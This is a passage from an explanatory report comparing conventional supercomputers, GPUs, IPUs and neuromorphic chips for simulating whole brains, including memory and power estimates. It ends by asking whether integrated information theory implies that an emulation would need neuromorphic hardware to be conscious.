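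CerebroSim delivers spikes using several threads in each process, and gives each thread its own share of the neurons so that no two threads change the same neuron's input at once. Every thread reads the full list of incoming spikes but follows only the synapses that lead to its own neurons. Reading the list several times is extra work, but no thread has to wait for another to finish writing. The program also keeps the synapses and their index in fast memory and starts fetching the next synapse while it handles the current one. Fetching further ahead made the program slower, because much of the extra data was never needed.

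The last method saves memory by leaving out empty index entries. Conventional formats keep an entry on each process for every neuron in the brain, including the many that have no targets there. Omitting the empty ones reduced CerebroSim's memory use to 65% of the original in a test on 144 nodes. CerebroSim can also recalculate synapses when a spike arrives instead of storing them, which reduced memory use to 21.8%.

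#### How well it ran

In the largest run, CerebroSim sustained 24.44 petaflops on 18,432 nodes. Each node has a peak of 120.6 trillion operations per second, so the program used about 1.1% of the combined peak of about 2,220 petaflops. This agrees with the earlier estimate of less than 2%. A machine with a tenth of the arithmetic units and the same memory and network might have run the model almost as fast. That is a good reason to design cheaper hardware for brain simulation, although the model did run on LineShine's existing hardware.

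When Feng and colleagues increased the number of nodes from 4,608 to 18,432, their whole-brain simulation achieved 94% of the ideal fourfold speedup. When they simulated half a brain, efficiency fell to 71% on the largest number of nodes because each node had too little calculation to hide the time spent on communication.

Feng and colleagues don't report how much brain time CerebroSim simulated, so how close it came to real time is unknown. They report that the calculation took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds as they enlarged the network and the machine together. If it covered 2,900 seconds of brain time, the simulation ran in about real time, and if it covered 10 seconds, it ran about 290 times slower. The speed can't be worked out from the petaflops figure alone, because that figure depends on how many operations the program performs for each neuron at each step.

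### Synapses that exist only when needed

Recalculating synapses instead of storing them is called procedural connectivity. It works because a computer's pseudorandom number generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. For example, a program that randomly draws 1,000 targets, strengths and delays for a neuron can store only the seed and repeat the draw each time the neuron fires. Izhikevich's 2005 program used this technique.

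This method uses less memory but more arithmetic, so it suits machines with spare arithmetic capacity. CerebroSim generates its random numbers on LineShine's matrix units, which are otherwise of little use for delivering spikes. Feng and colleagues report that this has a negligible effect on running time.

But the method works only for connections that the random number generator produced. Suppose a scan shows which 1,000 of a million nearby neurons a particular neuron connects to. There are about 2^11,400 possible lists, and a 64-bit seed can produce at most 2^64 of them, so the chance that any seed reproduces the right one is effectively zero. Compression could shorten the list, but if the targets followed no pattern, it would still take about 11,400 bits on average, plus more for the connection strengths. Learning causes a similar problem even in a randomly wired network, because the seed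 gives only each synapse's original strength and the program has to store every change.

A run that depended on procedural connectivity would therefore be little evidence of whether the machine could hold a scanned brain. Feng and colleagues don't say whether their largest run stored its synapses or recalculated them, but the memory it needed suggests that it stored them. At 8 bytes per synapse, and assuming the same proportions as in the 144-node test, the whole model would take about 1.2 petabytes with stored synapses and 0.4 petabytes with recalculated ones. About 700 nodes could hold the model with recalculated synapses, yet the whole-brain model needed at least 4,608. This isn't conclusive, because the index may take up a larger share of memory at full scale, and some nodes may fill up before others.

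The machine could have stored the synapses in memory. Its 18,432 nodes have 1.18 petabytes of fast memory and another 9.4 petabytes of slower memory. The fast memory could hold 100 trillion synapses at 8 bytes each, with some room left for the index. The version with synapses that learn, which needs 2.4 petabytes, would also fit, but it would run more slowly because it would have to use some of the slower memory.

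### Why none of these is an emulation

None of these models copies a particular brain. In Lu and colleagues' model, an average cortical voxel contains about 830,000 neurons. The MRI scan gives an estimate of how strongly that voxel connects to others, but it doesn't show individual synapses or which way signals travel along a bundle of fibres. Two people with the same scan could have different memories, and the program would give both the same randomly drawn network. The mouse model has more realistic cells, but it combines measurements from databases and doesn't reproduce the wiring of any one mouse.

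The two human-sized models also leave out much of what brains do, including learning and signal processing in dendrites. Feng and colleagues left out learning because they thought biologists didn't yet know enough to set its parameters across a whole brain. They also acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of such simulations and real brain scans. Zanichelli and colleagues describe work at this scale as feasibility studies with simplified biophysics. Thomas Nowotny, a University of Sussex researcher who helped develop procedural connectivity for GPUs, told New Scientist, as quoted by Tangermann, that "we can't make simulations of the brain", even if simulations can be the size of one.

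Still, much of what Lu and colleagues' simulation lacks is data. Their program loads tables that list each neuron's properties and connections. If someone had such tables from a scanned brain, with the same number of connections, the same computer could load them instead of the random ones. The real wiring might be harder to divide among the GPUs, and the program would need to handle delays and learning, but neither would require a different kind of machine.

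## How neuromorphic hardware works and how it compares

Neuromorphic chips move less data because they split memory into many small pieces and place each piece close to the circuits that use it. Most also do little until a spike arrives. Oliver Rhodes of the University of Manchester told Scallan (2026), in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing*, that his group's processors sleep when no spikes are coming in. He added that keeping information near where it is used saves energy but limits which algorithms the hardware can run.

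Neuromorphic machines vary widely in how closely they copy the brain. Some simulate neurons in ordinary software on small processors, while others use analogue circuits whose voltages behave like the voltage across a neuron's membrane.

### Small processors that exchange packets

The University of Manchester built its SpiNNaker machine from low-power ARM processor cores. Each chip has 18 cores, and each core has 96 kilobytes of its own memory for its program and the state of its neurons. The synapses don't fit there, so they are stored in 128 megabytes of ordinary memory that all the cores on a chip share, as *Robustness of spiking Deep Belief Networks to noise and reduced bit precision* describes. A core fetches the synapses it needs from this shared memory when a spike arrives, which makes each chip a small von Neumann machine.

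The unusual part is the network, which carries only tiny messages, a kind that ordinary computer networks handle badly. Each spike travels as a small packet that identifies the neuron that fired. *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware* (Rhodes, Peres and colleagues, 2019) describes a router on every chip, with a table of instructions for incoming packets. The router can pass a packet to any of six neighbouring chips, deliver it to cores on its own chip, or do both. The sending core transmits the packet once, and the routers copy it wherever the paths to its targets divide, much as an axon branches.

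Because the cores run software, programmers can choose the neuron model, but they have to use fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number has a set number of digits after the point. The designers planned for time steps of 1 millisecond. In the original software, a core could hold an incoming spike for only 16 time steps, so other cores had to store spikes with longer delays and forward them later.

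The largest SpiNNaker machine has over a million cores. *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, 2025) lists 235 million neurons for this machine and 5.2 billion for its successor, SpiNNaker2, in a chart that includes recently announced systems. SpiNNaker2 has the same design with newer chips, and its designers expect about ten times the density and energy efficiency.

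### Digital circuits for neurons

IBM's TrueNorth chip, released in 2014, has circuits that only simulate neurons. According to the Ritz Herald's *Decoding the Brain*, it has a million neurons and 256 million synapses and draws 65 milliwatts. The chip consists of 4,096 cores, each with 256 neurons and a grid of on-off synapses. A spike enters a core along one row of the grid and reaches every neuron whose synapse in that row is on. IBM had previously simulated two billion cores of this kind on the Sequoia supercomputer.

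Storing a synapse as a switch saves much space and energy. At 256 million synapses per chip, 100 trillion synapses would take about 390,000 chips, which together would draw only 25 kilowatts. But each neuron can have no more than 256 inputs, and a synapse can't have its own finely adjusted strength. Fitting a scanned brain into that design would lose much of what the scan measured. The largest TrueNorth system had 67 million neurons.

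Intel's Loihi 2 is more flexible because each core runs a short program for its neurons. Users can write their own models, again in fixed-point arithmetic. The core stores its synapses in 128 kilobytes of memory on the chip. When a neuron fires, its core sends messages that each specify a chip, a core and an entry in that core's memory. The entry lists the receiving neurons, with the strength and delay of each connection. The receiving core adds each strength to a ring buffer, as NEST does on a conventional machine.

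*Mainstream AI workloads too resource-hungry?* (Pereira, 2024) describes Hala Point as Intel's largest neuromorphic computer. The machine has 1,152 of these chips and room for 1.15 billion neurons.

### Circuits that behave like membranes

An analogue chip represents a neuron's membrane voltage with the voltage on a capacitor, rather than calculating it. A circuit lets the capacitor's charge leak away, so the two voltages follow the same kind of equation.

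Stanford University's Neurogrid simulated a million neurons in real time using analogue circuits. Spikes travelled between chips as digital messages, and a separate digital memory held the list of connections. To save space, neighbouring neurons shared synapse and dendrite circuits. This is a reasonable approximation if neighbours receive similar inputs, but an emulation has to give each neuron the particular inputs found in the scan.

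Heidelberg University's BrainScaleS systems run much faster than a brain. The BrainScaleS-1 circuits have a time constant 10,000 times shorter than a neuron's, so they emulate a day of brain activity in about nine seconds. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth et al., 2025) describes one module as an uncut silicon wafer with 384 connected chips, 196,000 neuron circuits and 43 million synapses. The largest system had about 20 wafers, with 3.9 million neurons in total.

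The newer BrainScaleS-2 chip has 131,072 synapses, 256 for each neuron circuit. A neuron with more than 256 inputs needs several circuits joined together. A typical neuron in a detailed model of cortex has 3,880 inputs, so it would need 16 circuits.

A digital simulator can wait for a late message before starting its next step. An analogue chip can't, because the voltages on its capacitors keep changing, so the faster it runs, the less time messages have to arrive. At 10,000 times real time, a delay of 1 millisecond between two neurons shrinks to 100 nanoseconds, in which light travels about 20 metres through optical fibre. A delay of 0.1 milliseconds allows only 2 metres. A human brain would need over two million BrainScaleS-1 wafers, and many of its spikes would have to travel too far to arrive on time, however good the network was. Slower analogue circuits such as Neurogrid's would avoid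 this problem.

### The case that brains need such machines

Some of the strongest recent arguments for neuromorphic hardware come from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) points out that GPUs work best on dense, regular networks, while real brains have sparse and irregular wiring. The largest GPU simulations used identical simple neurons and wiring generated from statistics, which suit GPUs better than a scanned brain would.

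The brain's size makes this worse. Wang and colleagues assume 10^15 synapses and estimate that storing their strengths alone would take about a petabyte, so even a simplified simulation of a human brain needs one of the world's largest computers. They expect simulations with more realistic neurons and synapses to easily exceed the capacity of exascale machines, which perform at least 10^18 operations per second. A simulation may also have to run much faster than real time, because learning and many neurological diseases develop over weeks or months.

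James Aimone, one of the paper's coauthors, put the point more strongly in the slides for a 2026 talk, *Is neuromorphic computing ready to deliver on its promise to advance neuroscience?* Aimone described simulating circuits on the scale of a connectome, a complete wiring diagram, as "intractable on conventional hardware" and wrote that neuromorphic hardware is now reaching the scale of brains.

Both the paper and the talk cite Wang and Aimone's *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (2024), a much more cautious two-page commentary on the human-sized GPU simulation by Lu and colleagues. Wang and Aimone estimate that the simulation captured about a tenth of the brain's synapses using about a tenth of an exascale machine's arithmetic capacity, and conclude that the largest existing computers are "in the ballpark" of what is needed to model every synapse. CerebroSim has since run twice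 as many synapses on a conventional supercomputer.

The figures that go far beyond existing computers appear in a chart of what might happen if modellers added random synapses, learning and dendrites. Wang and Aimone write that they "can only speculate" about how much computing these additions would require, and suggest "perhaps" shifting towards neuromorphic technology. The 2025 paper cites their commentary as suggesting that even modest realism needs far more than today's supercomputers can provide and probably requires neuromorphic hardware, which is a firmer conclusion than the commentary supports.

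Even if the speculation is right, it may not favour neuromorphic chips. Wang and Aimone think that learning and dendrites could eventually make neurons take more computation to simulate than synapses. The machine would then spend more of its time on arithmetic, which conventional processors do well. Cremonesi and Schürmann's estimates fit this view, since their model with detailed dendrites gained far less from having its data next to the processor than their simplest model did. A Loihi 2 core would have to solve the same dendrite equations with a short fixed-point program.

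A better argument for neuromorphic hardware is that a realistic brain emulation would have many types of neuron that need different calculations, and a GPU is fastest when it applies one instruction to many neurons at once. Cores that run independently, like those of SpiNNaker and Loihi 2, don't have this problem. But the cores of an ordinary processor also run independently, and LineShine has millions of them.

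### A fly's brain on Loihi 2

The Sandia group's best evidence is an experiment in which Wang and colleagues ran the existing whole-brain model of the fruit fly on 12 Loihi 2 chips. They say this was the first time a biologically realistic connectome of any substantial size had run on neuromorphic hardware.

Wang and colleagues merged the model's 50 million synapses into 15 million connections, one for each connected pair of neurons. These were hard to fit on the chips because the number of inputs varies so much between neurons. Most have a modest number, but one has 10,356. When the group stored every connection separately, the neurons with the most inputs didn't fit on any core. They had to be limited to 4,096 inputs each, and the model still filled 20 chips.

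A second layout solved the problem by sharing memory. Wang and colleagues rounded the connection strengths to 9-bit whole numbers, so that many of a neuron's inputs had the same strength and could share a memory entry. The largest number of entries for any neuron fell from 10,356 to 165, and the whole model fitted on 12 chips with no connections removed. However, a neuron had to send a separate message for every connection each time it fired. The method also requires fixed connection strengths, because synapses that share an entry can't change independently.

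To test the model, Wang and colleagues stimulated about 20 sugar-sensing neurons. They compared each neuron's average firing rate over ten runs with its rate in Brian 2, a conventional simulator, and the rates largely agreed. They reproduced the remaining differences in a third simulator by making the same simplifications, such as capping the 1,091 largest strengths. This is good evidence that they understood what caused the differences, although matching average rates is a weaker test than matching the timing of spikes.

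Brian 2 took 4.4 seconds to simulate one second of this experiment. Loihi 2 took 0.054 seconds, making it about 82 times faster. The paper's figure of roughly 350 times faster comes from lengthening Loihi 2's time step from 0.1 milliseconds to 1 millisecond.

These results come from a simulation in which only about 0.3% of the neurons were active. Wang and colleagues also made every neuron fire at a steady background rate. With time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, Loihi 2's advantage fell to 37 times at one spike per second and 2.4 times at 40 spikes per second. Loihi 2 ran slightly faster than real time at five spikes per second and slower than real time at ten.

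The choice of baseline matters even more. The paper doesn't name the processor that ran Brian 2, and it includes no GPU comparison. Brian 2's running time barely depended on the number of spikes, so it probably spent most of its time updating neurons. A GPU can update thousands of neurons at once.

Other measurements allow a rough comparison with GPUs. The 12-chip Loihi 2 system delivered about 100 million synaptic events per second with all its neurons firing 40 times per second. A single gaming GPU has delivered about 3.5 billion per second in a cortical model with more regular wiring. But Senk and colleagues note that the GPU simulator GeNN has to launch four small programs at every 0.1-millisecond step of that model. The launches take about 10 microseconds per step, so the simulator can't run much faster than ten times real time. Loihi 2 ran the sugar experiment almost 19 times faster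 than real time. It would therefore probably be faster than a GPU at simulating a fly brain with little activity, perhaps by a factor of two, and slower when activity is high. The slide in Aimone's talk that describes small connectomes as 100 times faster on neuromorphic hardware cites the sugar experiment.

### Room for synapses

Neuromorphic systems are further from brain scale than their neuron counts suggest. Hala Point has capacity for 1.15 billion neurons, more than 16 times the number in a mouse brain. But at 128 kilobytes per core and 120 cores per chip, it has only about 18 gigabytes of synaptic memory, while one current GPU can have 288 gigabytes. At full capacity, each neuron would have 16 bytes, enough for two ordinary 8-byte synapses. In the fly experiment, each chip held about 11,500 neurons, roughly 1% of its nominal capacity.

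The fast memory built into processors usually needs six transistors for each bit, while ordinary main memory needs one transistor and a capacitor. Memory on the chip therefore takes up much more silicon per bit.

| Hardware | Location of synapses | Synapses per chip | Chips needed for 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine processor | Fast memory next to the processor | 4 billion, at 8 bytes each | 25,000 |
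| TrueNorth | On the chip, as on-off switches | 256 million | 390,000 |
| SpiNNaker | Memory shared by 18 cores | 16 million, at 8 bytes each | 6 million |
| Loihi 2 | On the chip | 1.25 million connections, as in the fly run | 80 million |
| BrainScaleS-1 | On the wafer | 43 million per wafer | 2.3 million wafers |
| BrainScaleS-2 | On the chip | 131,072 | 760 million |

SpiNNaker and Loihi 2 chips are much smaller and use far less power than a LineShine processor, so chip counts don't translate directly into cost. Better packing would also reduce the number of Loihi 2 chips needed, since the fly run left over 40% of the memory unused. But if a petabyte of synapses makes a human brain too large for conventional machines, it is even further out of reach for the neuromorphic systems built so far.

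### The cortical microcircuit race

The fairest comparison between machines uses a model that many groups have run, Potjans and Diesmann's cortical microcircuit benchmark. It represents the tissue under one square millimetre of cortical surface, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. The neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire units, the synapses don't learn, and the model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds.

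The neuromorphic results were poor at first. In 2018, van Albada and colleagues' *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker and the Neural Network Simulation Software NEST* reported that SpiNNaker ran the model 20 times slower than real time and used 5.9 microjoules per synaptic event, almost the same as the 5.8 that NEST used on ordinary processors. In earlier tests with 1-millisecond steps and easier networks, SpiNNaker had used as little as 0.02 microjoules per event. Later in 2018, Knight and Nowotny's *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions* reported that a GPU was faster and more efficient than SpiNNaker, though Knight and Nowotny suspected that better software alone could make SpiNNaker much more efficient.

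The original software gave each core 80 neurons and made it process all the spikes those neurons received, including heavy background input. Rhodes and colleagues divided the work so that some cores updated neurons, some delivered spikes and some generated the background input. They also chose better starting voltages, because the old ones had made over 4,000 neurons fire in the first step. With these changes, the same type of chip ran the model in real time for 12 hours.

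A twentyfold gain without new chips makes any single comparison look unreliable. *Building on models* explains that custom hardware lacks the mature software of ordinary processors and GPUs, so good performance takes work at every level, from defining the problem to laying it out on the machine.

The table shows the best speeds listed in Senk et al. and Schöfmann et al. for each type of machine. An FPGA is a chip whose logic circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture, and an IPU is an AI processor from the British company Graphcore.

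| Machine | Year of result | Real-time factor | Nanojoules per synaptic event | Chip generation | What the power figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 2019 | 1.00 | 601 | 130 nm | Whole system, including cooling fans |
| Four 64-core processors | 2022 | 0.53 | 480 | 7 nm | Whole computers |
| One gaming GPU | 2023 | 0.27 | 74 | 5 nm | Whole workstation |
| neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 2023 | 0.05 | 48 | 28 nm | FPGA boards |
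| Four Graphcore IPUs | 2026 | 0.044 | 13 | 7 nm | IPU chips only |

The energy figures are not directly comparable because they count different components. The SpiNNaker measurement includes the power supplies, network switch and fans, while the IPU measurement leaves out the host computer. The published figure for a single FPGA, which ran the model at a factor of 0.79, falls from 21 nanojoules per event to 9 when only the FPGA's logic is counted.

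The chips also differ greatly in age. The last number in each description is the chip's manufacturing generation in nanometres, and a smaller number means more transistors fit into the same area. Senk and colleagues reason that the number of transistors grows with the inverse square of this figure, and that speed should grow with the number of transistors if the software can use them all. The results for ordinary processors and GPUs fit this pattern well. SpiNNaker and the FPGA systems are much faster than it predicts for chips of their age.

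Senk and colleagues project that reaching a factor of 0.1 on conventional chips would be difficult without major progress in algorithms, while SpiNNaker and FPGA designs could plausibly reach 0.01 on newer chips. This projection is better evidence for specialised hardware than the raw results, but it is optimistic. Going from 130 to 22 nanometres should make room for about 35 times as many transistors, yet the designers of SpiNNaker2 expect only about a tenfold improvement.

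The benchmark also doesn't require a machine to store individual connection strengths, which an emulation must do. Senk and colleagues report that the model passes its accuracy tests even if every connection strength is replaced by the average for its group, so a machine can do well without storing 300 million separate strengths. One FPGA system, which reached a factor of 0.25, regenerated its synapses from random seeds instead of storing them. The neuroAIx and IPU machines did store each synapse, so their results are more relevant to emulating a scanned brain.

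### On-chip memory without artificial neurons

The fastest machine in the table uses Graphcore's IPUs, which were designed to train and run AI models rather than to simulate brains. Each IPU has 1,472 programmable cores, and each core has its own 624 kilobytes of fast memory. A core can read any address in that memory in six clock cycles, or about 3 nanoseconds, while an ordinary core waits roughly 100 nanoseconds for main memory. Each core also runs six threads in turn, so the others can work while one waits. Scattered memory access therefore slows an IPU very little.

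Schöfmann and colleagues still had to get spikes to the right cores. They divided the neurons into 16 sending groups and gave each core only the synapses from one sending group to one set of receiving neurons. A core could then ignore spikes from the other 15 groups. Each core summed its share of the input, and the 16 cores serving the same receiving neurons combined their totals at the end of each step.

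Delivering spikes remained the slowest part. An average thread had 2.7 synapses to process in each step, but the busiest had about 18, and the others had to wait for it. Even so, the four chips ran about six times faster than the GPU. Changing the neuron model on these chips only requires recompiling, which takes seconds, while the same change on an FPGA often requires a new circuit design.

The neuroAIx machine nearly matched this speed while storing its synapses in memory outside the chips. Its circuits fetch the synapses before they are needed, without going through a processor core. Extra links between distant boards reduce the number of hops each spike makes. Placing memory beside the arithmetic units is therefore a good way to speed up a brain simulation, but a well-designed path to external memory can also work.

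These machines fall between conventional and neuromorphic hardware. They have many of the advantages that people attribute to neuromorphic chips, but none of their circuits imitate neurons. Kudithipudi and colleagues concede that brain-like features "do not offer a magical solution" and that engineers could reach the same improvements without copying biology, although they think copying is quicker. IBM has also moved in this direction with its newer NorthPole chip, which keeps memory close to the processing units, as TrueNorth did, but doesn't use neurons as its basic units.

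Memory capacity limits this approach. An IPU has about 0.9 gigabytes of memory, and the microcircuit needed all four chips. At the same number of synapses per chip, 100 trillion synapses would take 1.3 million IPUs, about 50 times the number of LineShine processors. Schöfmann and colleagues acknowledge that even the next larger benchmark models, which have at least ten times as many neurons, are hard to fit into on-chip memory.

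### The power a human brain would need

The energy figures give a rough estimate of the power needed to run a human brain in real time, at 10^14 synaptic events per second. The IPUs used about 13 nanojoules per event:

13 × 10^-9 joules × 10^14 per second = 1.3 × 10^6 watts

That is 1.3 megawatts, or 65,000 times the brain's 20 watts. The same calculation gives 7.4 megawatts for the GPU and 60 megawatts for SpiNNaker. BrainScaleS-1 used less than 12 nanojoules per event on a reduced version of the microcircuit, about the same as the IPUs, although its chips use manufacturing technology from around 2000. Analogue circuits may therefore have more room to improve, but they too are tens of thousands of times less efficient than the brain.

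At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 1.3 megawatts would cost about $1.1 million a year. This would be affordable for a first emulation, but the estimate is optimistic because it assumes that energy use grows only in proportion to the number of synaptic events. A human brain has over a million times as many neurons as the benchmark, and its spikes would have to travel much further. Even going from four IPUs to eight made the simulation slower. The figure of 13 nanojoules also leaves out cooling, the host computers and the network that would connect the chips, and it covers only simple neurons whose synapses don't learn.

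The microcircuit also produces an unusually large number of synaptic events, which lowers the chips' energy use per event. Its neurons fire about three times per second and have 3,880 synapses each, so each neuron produces roughly ten times as many events as in the estimate for the human brain. A computer that updates every neuron at every step uses energy on those updates whether or not any spikes arrive.

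The power drawn by idle hardware is a bigger problem. The four IPUs drew about 290 watts while running the microcircuit at 22.7 times real time. At the same load, 1.3 million IPUs would draw about 96 megawatts. Running a brain in real time would be a much lighter load, but the IPUs would have to cut their power by almost 99% between bursts of work to get down to 1.3 megawatts. Chips designed to stay idle until a spike arrives might come closer to this than IPUs do. Storing most of the synapses in external memory would reduce the number of chips but use more energy for each synapse fetched. A large AI data centre could supply even the full 96 megawatts.

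## Whether consciousness depends on the hardware

Some neuroscientists and philosophers think that an emulation on a conventional computer would not be conscious, however well it imitated the original person. Some of them think that the same emulation might be conscious on brain-like hardware. If consciousness does depend on the hardware, engineers could not produce it by adding processors or running the emulation for longer, as they can when a computer is too small or too slow. Asking the emulation would not settle the question, because it would claim to be conscious on either kind of hardware.

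The opposing view, computational functionalism, is that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever machine performs them. If this view is correct, a faithful emulation would be conscious on any computer that could run it, however slowly.

### Integrated information theory

The most detailed argument that hardware matters comes from integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. As Marshall, Findlay and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025), IIT starts from five features that its proponents think every experience has: it exists for its subject, is specific, forms a single whole, has definite limits and has an internal structure. The theory then requires the physical system behind the experience to have matching features, which it describes in terms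 of how the system's parts affect one another.

To apply the theory, researchers treat a system as a set of units that are each on or off. They draw up a table that gives the probability of each next state for each present state. In principle, they could fill in the table by putting the system into each state and observing which state follows.

They then calculate how much the system's present state determines about its own past and future, and how much of this would be lost if they cut the system into parts. They choose the cut that loses the least, and that loss is the system's integrated information, φ_s. Suppose two units each copy the other's state. Cutting the connections between them destroys their influence on each other, so φ_s is above zero. If each unit instead copies only its own state, the cut changes nothing, so φ_s is zero and according to the theory they are two separate systems.

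Many overlapping sets of units may have some integrated information. The set with the most is called a complex, and according to IIT only complexes are conscious. Researchers then work out the causes and effects of each smaller group of units inside the complex, and how these overlap. Adding up the integrated information of the groups, φ_d, and of the overlaps, φ_r, gives a total for the complex:

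Φ = Σφ_d + Σφ_r

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) gives the theory's current mathematics in full. Its central claim is that an experience is identical to a system's whole structure of causes and effects. In the theory, Φ measures how much consciousness there is, and the shape of the structure determines what the experience is like.

If integrated information theory (IIT) is right, a computer's experience depends on how its physical parts affect one another. Loading a different program changes the numbers in memory but not how the circuits are connected, so IIT's proponents argue that the computer's cause-effect structure stays much the same whatever it runs. On this view, a computer simulating a brain would not have the brain's cause-effect structure, and so would not have its experience.

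### A four-unit network on a 117-unit computer

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) tested this argument on a case small enough to calculate. They designed a simple computer to simulate a network of four units, P, Q, R and S, which has 16 possible states.

The computer has 117 units and resembles a von Neumann machine. Four of the units hold the simulated states of P, Q, R and S, and others hold a program that encodes the target's rules. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among several inputs, combines the present state with the program to find the next state. A buffer holds the result until a clock allows the four data units to change. The computer needs eight updates for each step of the target, but it reproduces the target's sequence of states for as long as it runs.

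The four-unit target forms a single complex with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole has a φ_s of zero and breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. Findlay and colleagues then simulated another four-unit network that followed a different rule. The new target's cause-effect structure was very different from the old one's, but the computer's structure remained simple and much the same.

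Marshall and colleagues report that analysing the computer in less detail made no difference. IIT allows researchers to group units and time steps, so larger parts of the computer, observed once every eight updates, might have behaved like P, Q, R and S. But the theory requires each group to be integrated in its own right, so researchers cannot simply count all the circuits involved in simulating P as one unit. The groups that qualified did not match the simulated network, and the bottlenecks in the computer still prevented a complex with a high Φ.

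Much of the disagreement between IIT and functionalism is about that requirement. If someone changed the stored value of P, the simulated Q would later respond as the real Q would. A functionalist can therefore say that the computer contains the target's pattern of causes, even though the influence passes through shared circuits. Under IIT, this pattern doesn't count because the parts that carry it are not properly integrated. The example therefore shows what IIT implies, but gives no independent reason to believe the theory.

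Nobody has done the same calculation for a real processor. Even 117 units can be divided into two groups in about 8 × 10^34 ways. Findlay and colleagues could analyse their computer only because its bottlenecks allowed shortcuts. Marshall and colleagues argue that the design could be extended to simulate a system of any size without changing the result.

### How well supported the theory is

IIT explains why people who lose most of their cerebellum don't report becoming less conscious, even though it has about four-fifths of the brain's neurons. According to *Consciousness* (Tononi and Koch, 2015), this is because the cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently. The theory also led to a clinical test in which researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse, record the electrical response and measure how hard the recording is to compress. The response is complex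 in people who are awake and much simpler during deep sleep or under anaesthesia.

These results don't help much in judging whether an emulation would be conscious. A faithful emulation would respond to a simulated pulse with the same complex pattern as the original brain, so it would pass the test whatever computer it ran on. The test supports the idea that a conscious brain needs integrated activity, which functionalists can also accept.

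Direct tests of IIT have had mixed results. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of rival theories, reported experiments on people that challenged parts of both IIT and global workspace theory. Global workspace theory explains consciousness by the broadcasting of information across the brain. Koch wrote in Scientific American that these two dominant theories reach opposite conclusions about whether machines can be conscious. Many people also find some of IIT's consequences hard to accept. For instance, Tononi and Koch say that a circuit with only a light sensor and a memory element could have a tiny amount of experience.

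### What Tononi and Koch conclude about neuromorphic machines

Tononi and Koch wrote in 2015 that digital computers would "experience next to nothing", even while running faithful simulations of the human brain. They don't think consciousness has to be biological. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a defence of IIT, states that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as people.

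On this basis, Koch told Communications of the ACM that a supercomputer simulating the brain in full biological detail would not be conscious, but that a machine with a very different architecture might be. The abstract of his talk *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?* makes the stronger claim that human-level consciousness "requires neuromorphic computer architectures".

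Marshall and colleagues, who include Tononi, are more cautious. They expect neuromorphic machines to be better candidates for consciousness because such machines lack the central bottlenecks of a von Neumann machine, but they have not yet analysed a neuromorphic machine. They propose to model a neuromorphic computer while it simulates a small target network, and they list three possible results. The computer might have hardly any cause-effect structure of its own, a rich structure that matches the target's, or a rich structure unrelated to the target's. In the last case, an emulation might be conscious without having the experiences the simulated person would have.

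### Whether existing neuromorphic chips would qualify

Koch mentioned IBM's TrueNorth project to GeekWire as an example of hardware that might reopen the question. It is a poor example under his own theory, IIT, because each TrueNorth core uses a single circuit to update its 256 neurons in turn. The neurons' voltages are numbers in memory and don't affect one another until that circuit processes them. Each core therefore has the kind of bottleneck that IIT's proponents blame for the 117-unit computer's poor result.

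Intel's Loihi 2 and Manchester's SpiNNaker have the same problem. In the fruit-fly experiment, each Loihi 2 core ran a program that simulated about a hundred neurons. The cores work in parallel and exchange spikes directly, so a set of cores might form a complex. But its units would be whole cores, each standing for neurons grouped because they fit together in memory, so its structure would not match that of a fly's brain. Marshall and colleagues add that, according to IIT, a system needs some real randomness to have alternative states of its own, while engineers design digital circuits to be deterministic.

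Analogue chips come closer because a neuron can have its own circuit with its own voltage. However, Neurogrid's neurons shared some of their circuits. BrainScaleS has a separate circuit for each synapse, but it sends spikes between distant neurons over shared digital links. Nobody has calculated whether those links would break up a complex.

If integrated information theory is right, a conscious emulation may need a separate physical circuit for every neuron and synapse. That would rule out simulating many neurons in turn on one fast circuit, as digital hardware does. The fact that a chip is sold as neuromorphic is therefore little evidence that it would meet this requirement.

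### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a well-known argument for the opposite conclusion in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If the fully electronic brain has no experience, experience must have disappeared at some point during the replacement.

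Chalmers imagined replacing a person's neurons one by one with electronic copies. If consciousness vanished suddenly during this process, a single neuron would make the difference between full consciousness and none. If it faded gradually, the person would, halfway through, describe a vivid red while experiencing only a faint pink, and would be completely wrong about this despite thinking clearly. Chalmers found both outcomes implausible. He also imagined a switch that alternates between part of a brain and an electronic copy of that part. If the two produced different experiences, the person's experience would flip back and forth without the person noticing. He concluded that experience depends only on a system's functional organisation, meaning the pattern of causal interactions among its parts, and not on what the parts are made of, which he called the principle of organisational invariance.

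The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta doubts that chips could replace neurons. According to *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, she argues that a perfect replacement would have to be much closer to a duplicate than any electronic substitute is. Her doubt is reasonable for surgical replacement, since a chip would have to handle all the chemicals that pass between living cells. It is a weaker objection to emulation, where the neighbouring neurons are also simulated and the only open question is whether the model includes enough detail.

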